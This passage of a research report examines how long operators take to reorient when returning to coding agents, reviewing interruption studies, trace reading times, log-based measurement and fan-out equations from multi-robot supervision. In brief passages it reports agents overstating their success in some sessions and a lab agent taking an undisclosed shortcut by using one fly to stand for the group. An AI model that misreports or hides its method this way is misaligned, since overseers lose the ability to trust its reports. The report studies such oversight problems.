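The average also overstates the usual absence. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long absences must have pulled the average up. In 90% of cases, people went back on their own initiative, after about 21 minutes on average. In the rest, a call, a visit or a remark through the cubicle wall brought them back, after an average of just over an hour. As in the Calgary records, people stayed away longer when they had interrupted themselves (29 minutes) than after other interruptions (23 minutes),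 although the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Mark and colleagues found signs that reorienting took time and effort, but they did not measure how long it took. One person described forgetting which tests they had already done and said "I might retest the same thing". Others worked on something else until they remembered what they had been doing before.

The figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds comes from observations of 36 people. In Gallup's interview *Too Many Interruptions at Work*, Mark said that people resumed 82% of interrupted work the same day, taking that long on average and working on about two other tasks in between. Mark's (2008) slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking*, give the same time and put the number of other working spheres at 1.92. In both sources, the time runs from the interruption until the person returns to the task, so it excludes the reorientation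 that follows.

The slides also describe a separate experiment in which people handled email with and without interruptions. After subtracting the time spent on the interruptions, Mark found that interrupted people finished faster but wrote less, and reported more stress, frustration and effort. Email is much easier to resume than programming, but a 23-minute delay after each interruption would almost certainly have shown up in the results.

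The research measured how long people took to return to an interrupted task, and they spent most of that time on other work. Early popular accounts kept this meaning. In 2005, the journalism institute Poynter quoted an article in which workers took 25 minutes "to return to that task". UC Irvine's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016) still mentions the two tasks people did in between. But other accounts came to present the interval as time lost to poor concentration. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a summary of a Forbes article, describes the same research as finding that people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus". Robyn Schelenz wrote for the University of California's newsroom that recovery takes almost half an hour.

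In the Gallup interview, Mark said the team repeated one analysis without interruptions of two minutes or less, on the assumption that people should be able to reorient after those. Mark's research has only this assumption about brief switches. The assumption is reasonable for a document that stays the same, but less so for code that an agent is changing.

### The 10 to 60 minutes in writing about coding agents

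Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) give even longer recovery times in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, but the paper they cite does not report them. The times are 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. Bui and Evangelopoulos use them to argue that an agent should consider how much a message will disrupt a developer before sending it. They cite *Breaking the Flow* (2024) and credit it to Meyer and others, but Ma, Huang and Leach wrote it.

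Ma and colleagues had 20 computer science students complete a noughts-and-crosses game, answer questions about short programs, and test and review changes to a data structure. While the students worked, messages popped up on the screen and a student or a professor came into the room with a question. None of the work involved software architecture or security.

Two of the four pop-ups, both of which appeared to come from the researcher in charge, reliably increased the time students spent on questions about short programs. Each added an average of 164.5 seconds per problem. Ma and colleagues subtracted the length of in-person interruptions but describe no such correction for pop-ups, so the extra time probably includes reading and answering the message. Recovery itself would then have taken less than three minutes.

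The results are also evidence against the claim that harder work takes longer to recover. Interruptions added 230 seconds to the easiest problem. They added only 24 seconds to the hardest, and that increase was not reliable. Some of the effects were probably noise. For example, among students who saw an advertisement during code review, those who also had a visitor finished about half an hour sooner than those who did not, and the visit is unlikely to have saved them that much time.

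ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says*, an article for software developers, also credits *Breaking the Flow* with finding that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to return to editing code. It adds that they take 30 to 45 minutes to recover the full context. Neither figure is in the study. The 10 to 15 minutes probably comes from Parnin's blog post, which gives the rule in almost the same words.

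Academic papers can introduce similar errors. Abad and colleagues cite Parnin and Rugaber for the claim that programmers often spend 15 to 30 minutes rebuilding context. Parnin and Rugaber did not report that range for edit lag, but many of the programming sessions they studied lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the two figures may have been confused. Bui and Evangelopoulos warn that findings about real-time interruptions may not apply to messages from agents, which a developer can often answer later.

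### What each figure times

None of these studies measured reorientation time, and only some of their figures overlap with it.

| Source | Figure | What it times | Can it stand in for reorientation time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parnin and Rugaber | Under 1 minute in 10% of programming sessions, over 30 minutes in about 30% | First activity after a break of at least 15 minutes, until the first edit | Only as a rough guide after long absences. It includes reading the task needed anyway, and the code had mostly not changed. |
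| Parnin and Rugaber | Under 1 minute in 35% of programming sessions | The same, when the first edit was in the last method edited | The closest match, but to an agent that has done nothing since the operator left |
| Parnin's blog post | 10 to 15 minutes | A summary of edit lags | Only with the limits of edit lag, and it hides the variation |
| Van Solingen's interviews | 15 minutes | Programmers' impressions of their recovery | No, it is an estimate from memory |
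| Abad and colleagues | Longer suspension after self-interruptions | How long developers left a task, and how many others they took on | No, it describes the absence |
| Iqbal and Horvitz | 8 to 9.5 minutes | Switch to an alert, until the return to any suspended program | No, it describes the absence |
| Iqbal and Horvitz | 11 to 16.5 minutes | That return, until the person was active in the suspended task | No, it mixes recovery with other activity |
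| Mark and colleagues | 25 minutes 26 seconds | Interruption, until the return to the task on the same day | No, it is mostly other work |
| Mark | 23 minutes 15 seconds | The same, for 36 people | No, it is mostly other work |
| Ma and colleagues | 164.5 seconds | Extra time on a short problem after certain pop-ups | Only as a hint for very brief interruptions to unchanged work |
| Bui and Evangelopoulos | 10 to 15 and 30 to 60 minutes | Unknown, because the study they cite has no such figures | No |

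## What an operator must rebuild on returning to an agent

An operator who returns to an agent's session has to catch up on work they did not do and may not have watched, so they cannot rely on memory alone.

### Six steps of a return

In the import example, the developer opened the session at 2:27 and understood the agent's question by 2:31. In those four minutes they had to do six things, though people do not always do them in this order:

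1. Find the right session.
2. Recall the instruction.
3. Learn what the agent has changed since.
4. Learn why it made those changes.
5. Judge whether to rely on the results it reports.
6. Work out what it needs now.

The session was easy to find because a marker had appeared on its window. Recalling the instruction is harder than it looks, because the prompt contains only part of it. Park and colleagues observed one developer who explained that a written plan never includes everything they intend. The agent guesses at the rest, and the developer sees the guesses only when reviewing the result. The import prompt specified three retries but omitted that one bad line should not stop an import of thousands of records. The developer had to remember this before answering the agent.

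The reasons for a change can be harder to recover than the change itself, because the agent makes most of the detailed decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using a language model to attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In the import session, the developer decided on three retries, while the agent decided to keep the limit in a settings file and to retry every kind of error. The developer can't remember the reasons for decisions they never made, so they have to find them in the trace or ask.

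The last step is to recognise what kind of response the agent needs, which may be an answer, a correction, a review, a new task or nothing. Deciding the content of that response counts as interaction time, but in practice the two overlap because developers rarely assess an agent's work in a single pass. One of Park and colleagues' participants first checked how many tests passed, then tried the feature by hand. When developers found a problem, they either instructed the agent again or fixed the code themselves, then went back to reviewing.

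### What a status light can show

Many tools label each session as running, waiting or finished. These labels help with some steps more than others. Mica Endsley, an engineer known for research on pilots, divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving, understanding and predicting. The table sorts the six steps by these levels.

| Step | Level | What a status light shows | What the operator still has to read |
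|---|---|---|---|
| Find the session | Perceiving | Which agent has stopped | The session's name |
| Recall the instruction | Understanding, since it supplies the goal | Nothing | The original prompt and later corrections |
| Learn what changed | Perceiving | Only that the agent has been working | Edits, commands and their results |
| Learn why | Understanding | Nothing | The agent's messages around each choice |
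| Judge the results | Understanding | Nothing | Test output, the new code or the running program |
| Work out what the agent needs | Predicting | Whether it is waiting for an answer | The question, and what would follow from each answer |

A light covers part of the first level and very little of the other two, but that part still matters. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed stepped in most often when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They most consistently missed the questions and errors, which a visible marker would help them notice.

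But agents seldom stop to ask questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it. Users interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. In nearly all the rest, a status light would have shown "finished".

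Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The percentage is approximate because a language model did the labelling, but it suggests that operators can learn little from a "finished" light about whether the work is acceptable and have to look at the work itself.

### What developers find hardest

The 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed return to agents all day. In June 2026 they estimated that 45.3% of their coding time went to parallel sessions, 48.6% to a single session and 6.1% to coding without AI. Most ran two to four sessions at once. The most a developer had tried was usually between three and eight, although one had sent small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. They typically started a second session because they were waiting for the first.

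All 14 participants described extra work coordinating and monitoring the sessions. One said that moving between different features left the brain "fried quickly". Another sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in one session. A third could concentrate on one window but returned to another and "couldn't remember or even find what I had told Copilot to do". This developer could not recover the instruction, so the return failed at its second step.

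The participants were enthusiasts at one company's research organisation, and half were PhD interns, so their estimates show how early adopters work but can't be used to estimate how much of their time developers in general spend on parallel sessions.

Long and colleagues also surveyed another 16 developers at the company before those developers tried the team's monitoring tool. Their answers give a rough idea of which steps cause trouble.

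| Difficulty | Developers reporting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the agents' decisions | 15 |
| Switching between sessions is mentally taxing | 14 |
| Keeping track of concurrent sessions | 11 |
| Missing changes in an agent's status | 11 |
| Spending effort to reconstruct progress | 11 |
| Recalling what had already been done | 11 |
| Knowing when to intervene | 10 |

Four more of them struggled with why changes were made than with what had changed. The difference is small, but it makes sense because a developer can list the changed files with one command, whereas the reasons may be scattered through a long conversation or missing from it.

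Fifteen of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so some of these difficulties may fade with practice. They probably don't disappear, since the more experienced interviewees had similar complaints. The survey also counted how many people had each difficulty but didn't measure how much time they lost to it.

Some developers do part of the catching up before they return. Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents and found that keeping up an understanding of the agents' work was a separate demand from checking that it was correct. One developer read the code and talked with the model while it was working. Others wrote the difficult architectural parts themselves so that they would still understand the system. Reading along shortens the time needed to reorient but leaves less time for other work during the run.

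Most of the Reddit discussion was about what happens after an agent stops. In the first 30 threads they coded, Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work, 73 about watching an agent run and 74 about waiting. They chose threads that discussed supervision a lot, so these counts show what keen users discuss, not how they divide their time.

### How long it would take to read everything

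In principle, an operator could complete most of the steps by reading the whole trace. Long and colleagues, citing Anthropic, write that a single task generates about 3,200 words. But Anthropic's figure is the output per prompt, and only in sessions where its model rated the person an expert at the task. Across all sessions, the average was 2,400 words per prompt, and in typical novice sessions it was about 600.

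Traces can be much longer when several agents work together. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's report on supervising agents, describes five agents that exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east.

The average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert that Long and colleagues cite. Dividing each word count by that speed gives the following times.

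| Output to read | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt in a typical novice session | 600 | 2.5 minutes |
| One prompt in an average session | 2,400 | 10 minutes |
| One prompt in an expert session | 3,200 | 13 minutes |
| The birthplace question | 7,230 | 30 minutes |

In the four minutes of the import example, the developer could read about 950 words, less than a third of what one expert prompt produces. An operator who sent one such prompt to each of three agents would need 40 minutes to read all the output. Meanwhile, the agents would sit idle or produce more to read.

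The median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds. An agent writing continuously for that long could produce enough text to take an operator two to three minutes to read.

These times are a rough guide. Anthropic does not say whether its word counts include code, which people read more slowly than prose. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while an agent writes 140 to 200. Operators can safely skip long stretches of a trace, such as lists of passing tests, but someone who returns to several agents an hour still has to skim their output or rely on summaries.

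One of Long and colleagues' interviewees found lengthy logs overwhelming and asked agents for summaries instead. Another read the notes that the sessions left behind and said, "I'm not looking at code". The literature review in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) likewise describes developers making spot checks and using rules of thumb. It also cites a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced.

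### Judging what the agent reports

Short summaries speed up the third step, learning what changed, but can make the fifth harder. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives two reasons. A short summary may leave out the point where the agent took the decisive action. And if the system that did the work also explains it, checks it and states how confident the user should be, the user has no independent evidence.

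Experiments support the concern about missing detail. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) found that people felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions and missed errors in them. Grouping the steps into summaries shortened the lists but could hide mistakes in how the agent had carried out the steps.

Developers look for evidence that they can check quickly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned with them, watched them run and reviewed their work afterwards. Reviewing agent-written code was difficult, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

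This rule takes seconds to apply and is much better than trusting the word "done", but tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. In the import example, all the tests passed despite the faulty retry rule. The developer noticed the fault by reading the code, which took much of the four minutes.

A correct result can also hide a faulty method. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the answer.

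How deeply an operator has to check depends on what they need from the work. The developer can judge the new empty-list message by reading it, because how the agent arrived at the wording hardly matters. For the flies, or for an import that will run unattended every night, the method matters as much as today's result. Two traces of equal length can therefore take very different amounts of time to review.

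Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker than reading the trace, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Agents also sometimes overstate their success. An analysis cited by Baumann and colleagues found this in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Even at that low rate, operators still need to check, because they don't know in advance which sessions are affected.

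### No direct measurement yet

No published study appears to have timed how long operators take to reorient to an agent. The closest figures come from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which reports that people spent 23.9 and 13.8 seconds intervening while working with agents on web tasks. These people were collaborating with the agent, so they had much less to catch up on than an operator who has been busy elsewhere. The figures are also closer to interaction time than to reorientation time, because they count what people did when they stepped in.

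Long and colleagues' controlled trial of their monitoring tool did not fill this gap, because it counted completed tickets and asked participants to rate how easily they recovered context. The researchers add that their 20-minute working periods may understate the context-switching cost, because people can keep more of a short session in mind.

### Measuring reorientation from logs

A method from customer support research could be adapted here. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support workers at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. These workers answer several customers' text chats at once. At the start of a typical chat, a worker was handling 2.68 chats.

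Ni and colleagues inferred when a worker had turned away from a customer using only the times of messages. If a worker sent a message in one chat and their next message in another, they counted as having left the first chat until they wrote in it again. Across 2.56 million chats, the average length was 466 seconds, and the worker was away for 181 of those seconds.

The method needs no cameras or extra software, so it works on a very large scale. Longer absences went with lower ratings and more repeat contacts, so the method also seems to measure something customers notice, although they may simply have disliked waiting.

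Anyone with the prompts from all of an operator's sessions could apply the same rule. It would identify real switches, which the gap between two prompts in a single session can't do. But the rule counts time away until the next message, so it includes time spent reading after coming back. To separate absence from reorientation, a log also has to record when the operator opens the session. Reorientation time can then be measured from that moment to the first substantive instruction.

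The import example shows what each measure would capture if the developer sent the import agent its last message at 2:00 and wrote to another agent before returning.

| Measure | Start | End | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time away by the Alibaba method | 2:00 | 2:33 | 33 minutes | Absence, reorientation, deciding and writing |
| Opening the session to sending the first substantive instruction | 2:27 | 2:33 | 6 minutes | Reorientation, deciding and writing |
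| The same, without the writing | 2:27 | 2:32 | 5 minutes | Reorientation and deciding |
| True reorientation time | 2:27 | 2:31 | 4 minutes | Reorientation only |

Subtracting the writing time is feasible. Alibaba's logs record how long the cursor is active in the message box, and a coding tool could do the same. Subtracting the minute spent deciding is harder, because someone weighing an answer looks the same in a log as someone still reading.

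"Substantive" needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. It should cover anything that settles what happens next, such as an answer, a correction, a new task or the acceptance of finished work. It should exclude "carry on" when the operator has not looked at anything, and questions like "what did you change?", which are part of reorienting. Such questions may be common, since 18.2% of prompts in SWE-chat asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, the most common specific purpose. A clock that stopped at the first prompt of any kind would often stop too soon.

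It is also hard to measure when an operator starts to reorient. Ten of Long and colleagues' 14 interviewees kept every session in view on one or more screens, so they could begin to reorient without opening anything. The other four gave each agent a full screen, and switching windows clearly marks a return only for people who work this way. For the rest, researchers would need eye tracking, or would have to accept that the logs don't capture the first part of the process.

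After the operator opens a session, the log can't show whether they are reading the trace, inspecting the code in another program or talking to a colleague. Ni and colleagues face a similar problem, because looking up a customer's order leaves no message. Long pauses are also common in agent sessions. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of activity that included 35,037 coding-agent sessions, and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working. If researchers counted every pause before a prompt as reorientation, they would mostly be measuring time spent on other things, such as lunch, meetings and sleep.

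One remedy is to study a small group closely and use the results to correct the larger logs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) similarly labelled each stretch of recorded activity with what the programmer was doing, for an earlier kind of coding assistant. Programmers spent about half of an average session in activities connected with the assistant, but only 4.2% waiting for its suggestions. Labels like these could show how much time operators returning to an agent spend reading the trace, checking the code or doing something unrelated.

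If a study measured only speed, careless answers, such as typing "skip it" at 2:28, would also score well. The study would have to check whether each instruction was sound, for example by having another developer review it, or at least by counting how often operators reverse an instruction soon afterwards. It would also have to report the returns that end without an instruction, because some of those operators will have seen that all was well and others will have given up.

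Like edit lag, the time after a return includes reading that the task required anyway. To measure how much time being away adds, researchers could compare returns with cases in which the same operator stayed with the agent until it stopped and the output was similar in amount and difficulty.

Each public data set supplies part of what this would take. SWE-chat includes the wording of prompts, so researchers can tell a correction from a request for an explanation. *TraceLab* (2026), another collection of coding-agent logs, removes the wording but keeps the length and time of each message and a pseudonym for each user. Researchers can use it to follow a person from one session to another, but not to tell whether a short message was a decision or a "thanks". Both data sets record only the messages between person and agent, so neither shows when someone opened a window and started to read. Iqbal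 and Horvitz collected that information for office workers in 2007, and a study that recorded window changes alongside prompts could do the same for operators.

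## How reorientation time limits the number of agents one person can supervise

An operator who is catching up on one agent cannot direct another, so the longer catching up takes, the fewer agents one person can keep at work. Researchers who study people controlling several robots call this number fan-out, and in the early 2000s they developed a simple equation for it. The equation also works for software agents, as long as reorientation time is counted exactly once.

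### The equation for robots

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive fan-out by fitting one period of time into another. Suppose that all the robots are alike and that each has its own task. After the operator instructs a robot, it works acceptably for its neglect time, NT. Meanwhile the operator can attend to other robots, each of which takes up the interaction time, IT. The number of others that fit is NT divided by IT, and the original robot makes one more:

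FO = NT/IT + 1

If the neglect time is three times the interaction time, the operator can look after three other robots, or four in all. With a fifth, the operator would get back to each robot too late.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the same equation from the share of a person's time that one robot takes, which is IT/(NT + IT). If a robot takes a quarter of someone's time, that person can supervise four such robots, so fan-out is one divided by the share.

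Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a slightly different formula, which divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, including while the operator is still attending to it. A car moves the whole time its driver is steering but can hardly be left alone, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot stands still while someone spends a day setting it up, then runs for months, so its fan-out is much higher.

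The two versions give the same number when a robot keeps working throughout the interaction. When the robot stands still, Olsen and Wood's version gives one fewer robot. A coding agent that has stopped with a question is like the factory robot, so an operator with a fan-out of four would have three agents running at any moment and a fourth waiting for an answer. Four sessions would therefore produce less than four times the output of an agent that never stops.

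Olsen and Wood tested their equation in races. Eight people at a time searched simulated mazes for ten targets, and each had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. They tested three kinds of robot, all with the same controls. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second kind bounced off and tried again, and the most capable planned a route around anything within sensor range.

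Average fan-out was 1.46 with the simplest robots, 2.94 with the bouncing ones and 5.11 with the planners. Activity time rose almost in proportion to fan-out, so dividing activity time by fan-out gave nearly the same interaction effort for all three. Olsen and Wood had predicted this because all three used the same controls. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept nine planners moving.

The races are good evidence that fan-out rises with the time a robot can run alone. They are weaker evidence about interaction time, which Olsen and Wood had to calculate from those two quantities because most of an interaction happens in the operator's head, where they could not observe it.

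### Where the equation already counts reorientation

Olsen and Goodrich list four parts of interaction effort: choosing which robot to help, "context acquisition", planning what the robot should do, and turning the plan into commands. Context acquisition means understanding the robot's situation after a switch, which is most of what this report calls reorientation. They suggest it is probably the largest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are, but they did not measure its contribution.

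Olsen and Goodrich's definition of interaction time already includes reorientation, so adding reorientation to their interaction times counts the same minutes twice. In the import example, the developer spent four minutes reorienting and two deciding and writing, so the interaction took six minutes under this definition. With a neglect time of 20 minutes, fan-out is 20/6 + 1, or 4.3. Counting the four minutes twice would lower it to 3.0, and leaving them out would raise it to 11.

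To keep the two apart, let I be the time spent deciding and instructing once oriented, and R the reorientation time:

FO = NT/(I + R) + 1

Finding the right session belongs to R, because it is the first step of a return.

Crandall and colleagues describe a "switching interval" after the operator turns back to a robot, during which its performance may keep falling because the operator does not yet understand its state. They also describe neglect time as lasting until performance climbs again, which would put this interval at the end of neglect time. A later paper, *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), explicitly includes orienting in interaction time. Figures for neglect time or interaction time may therefore not be comparable across robot studies.

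The switching interval also matters for agents that are still running. While the operator reads, an agent that is extending a faulty retry rule to more files makes its work worse, unlike one that has stopped to ask a question. The operator therefore has to return early enough to finish reading before the work becomes unacceptable.

### Different agents, different switch costs

The agents in a real session are rarely alike. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replace a single estimate of how many robots one person can supervise with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. If switching takes significant time, the time for each of the other robots has to include the switch.

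Suppose an operator supervises three agents with neglect times of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and each needs four minutes of decisions and instructions. Without switch costs, the operator can deal with the other two in eight minutes and return to the most demanding agent in time. If each switch adds three minutes of reorientation, the other two take 14 minutes, and the most demanding agent waits for four. The simple equation uses the average neglect time of 20 minutes and gives a fan-out of 3.9, so it can overestimate how many agents one person can supervise when neglect times differ.

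The delay from switching tasks can be long, and it varies with the task. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes an experiment by Squire and colleagues in which people commanded teams of simulated robots. Switching tasks, especially when automation was involved, slowed their responses by several seconds, as did switching between attack and defence.

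It is less clear whether each switch takes longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich expected that it would. Olsen and Wood found some support for this by slowing the robots down, which lets people leave each one alone for longer and so run more of them. When the bouncing robots ran at a fifth of their top speed, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44 and the calculated interaction effort rose from 2.53 to 3.51. Crandall and Cummings, who timed interactions more directly, found no increase. People with eight robots spent about two seconds less on each interaction than people with two.

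Both experiments showed the robots on a map, so supervisors could see a robot's position and much of its situation at a glance. They had no more to learn about a robot that had waited at its goal for a minute than about one that had just arrived. A supervisor usually has more to catch up on after a software agent has run for another 20 minutes, so the steady interaction times in Crandall and Cummings's experiment are weak evidence that reorientation times for agents would also stay steady.

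Switching between robots may also slow people down less when they can choose which robot to help. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had people search a simulated building with several robots that sometimes got stuck. Each person worked under several arrangements, including one where they saw every alarm and chose which robot to help, and another where they saw one alarm at a time, in order of arrival. When people could choose, they were quicker to mark the victims they saw, even though all the failures were equally hard to fix and the order should not have mattered.

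The imposed switches took people almost the same distance as the switches they chose, although Lewis and colleagues had suspected that imposed switches led to more distant robots, whose surroundings people knew less well. Another possibility, which Olsen and Goodrich had warned of, is that users who do not choose the switch themselves may take longer to understand a robot's situation because they do not know why the software picked it.

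### Time lost before anyone notices

The most widely quoted reduction in fan-out comes from *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) and has little to do with reorientation.

Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but the operator had to replan when threats appeared or targets changed. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

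Cummings and Mitchell compared four versions of the mission schedule, each used by three people. The first was a table of times, and the second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and recommended changes. With the fourth, known as management by exception, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

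The researchers divided the time that drones spent waiting for the operator into three kinds.

| Kind of wait | When it occurs | Average | Does it include reorientation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | Yes, but not as a separate figure |
| Queue | While the operator finishes with another drone | 35.0 s | No |
| Loss of situational awareness | While the operator does not realise that a drone needs help | 263.7 s | Not by definition |

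Most of the drones' waiting time passed before anyone noticed that they needed help. This delay made up 63% of total waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. It varied widely, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds.

Cummings and Mitchell then added the waits to the equation:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) is the sum of the queue waits and the unnoticed waits. In the harder session, these waits lowered the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the schedule display. The 36% reduction was for management by exception, where the drones handled the firing themselves but people failed to notice some of the problems left to them.

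The interaction wait, which includes reorientation, is part of IT in both the old and new equations. The fall of up to 67% therefore comes from queues and unnoticed problems, and does not measure the time needed to regain context. Cummings and Mitchell name cognitive reorientation as a further source of delay, but they could not measure it because their software recorded when someone selected a drone but not when that person understood its situation.

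Some reorientation time may have been counted as time when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. The software counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing while a drone needed help, so someone who studied the map for 20 seconds before clicking on the drone would have looked inactive. This is unlikely to account for most of the 263.7 seconds, but with three people per display, the figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest overlap.

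People using the display that recommended changes fixated on improving the schedule to avoid busy periods the computer had predicted, and neglected the drones' current problems. Long queues then built up late in the session. An operator who keeps refining the plan for one coding agent while two others sit blocked would be in a similar position.

Alerts can shorten the time an agent waits unnoticed, but not the time a person needs to reorient. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. When the robot could follow a series of waypoints by itself, people were slower to notice that it had stopped than when they steered it directly. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

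### Why the predictions are often too high

Crandall and Cummings checked several versions of the equation against what people could manage. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. Any robot still inside after eight minutes was lost. People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, then the number levelled off. But they also lost more robots with teams of six or eight. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

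The original equation gave no stable answer because its prediction rose with the size of the team being measured. Neglect time was longer in larger teams. People with two robots had time to spare and kept redirecting any that seemed to be wandering, which cut each period of neglect short. Those with eight left each robot alone until it arrived, and they also sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer.

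Including the waits made the predictions more consistent but too low, possibly because the equation then counts some minutes twice. A robot waits in the queue while the operator attends to another, and the equation already counts that attention as interaction time.

The neglect time that the equation needs therefore depends on the operator as well as the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long the operator believes it can. The robot's actual ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the more the operator's belief differs from it, the further the operator falls below that limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the paper's own model came closer.

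A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a different simulated setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments with the same result. Perkins adds that commanding robots in groups lets one person control more of them but makes each robot harder to observe and direct.

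Operators of coding agents can check too often or too rarely. If an agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and each return takes seven, including reorientation, the operator's fan-out is 3.9. A nervous operator who checks every five minutes cuts the effective neglect time to five minutes and the fan-out to 1.7. If the agent goes wrong after eight minutes but the operator still leaves it alone for 20, the fan-out appears to be 3.9, but it is only 2.1 when the equation counts only the time the agent works acceptably.

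Even a correct fan-out is an upper limit, because it leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of a fan-out of 3.9 is 2.7, so an operator who wants to stay within that limit would supervise two agents of this kind, or perhaps three.

### An illustrative calculation

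In a hypothetical example, each agent works for 20 minutes and then stops until the operator returns. The operator then needs four minutes to decide what the agent should do next and instruct it. If the operator could understand every session instantly, fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) would be 20/4 + 1, or 6. If the operator must also spend three minutes reading to reorient, each return takes seven minutes and fan-out falls to 20/7 + 1, or about 3.9.

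So far reorientation has been the same on every return. Suppose instead that it takes one minute plus a tenth of the absence:

R = 1 + 0.1 × absence

After 20 minutes away, R is still three minutes. With up to three agents, the operator can return to each as soon as it stops, so every visit takes seven minutes and the operator has time left over. With four or more, the operator is always busy, and every agent has to wait after it stops.

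The absence from any one agent is then the time spent on all the others. If there are n agents and each visit takes V minutes, the absence is (n − 1) × V, so:

V = 4 + 1 + 0.1 × (n − 1) × V

Solving for V gives V = 5/(1 − 0.1 × (n − 1)). With four agents, a visit takes about 7.1 minutes (5/0.7), so the operator completes about 8.4 interventions an hour (60/7.1). An intervention is a return that ends with an instruction and restarts the agent.

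The last column of the table instead assumes that R stops growing when the agent stops producing work, so R never exceeds three minutes.

| Agents | Minutes per visit if R keeps growing | Interventions per hour if R keeps growing | Interventions per hour if R stops at 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
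| 6 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 8.6 |

If reorientation time (R) keeps growing, output peaks at four agents and then falls. With eight, the operator is away from each agent for nearly two hours at a time, needs almost 13 minutes to catch up, and completes fewer interventions than with two agents. Each intervention starts 20 minutes of work, so an average of only 1.2 of the eight agents would be running, compared with 2.8 when there are four.

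If R stops rising at three minutes, output levels off at about 8.6 interventions an hour, however many agents the operator adds. The two assumptions give almost identical results up to four agents, so someone who has only run three or four could not tell from experience which one applies.

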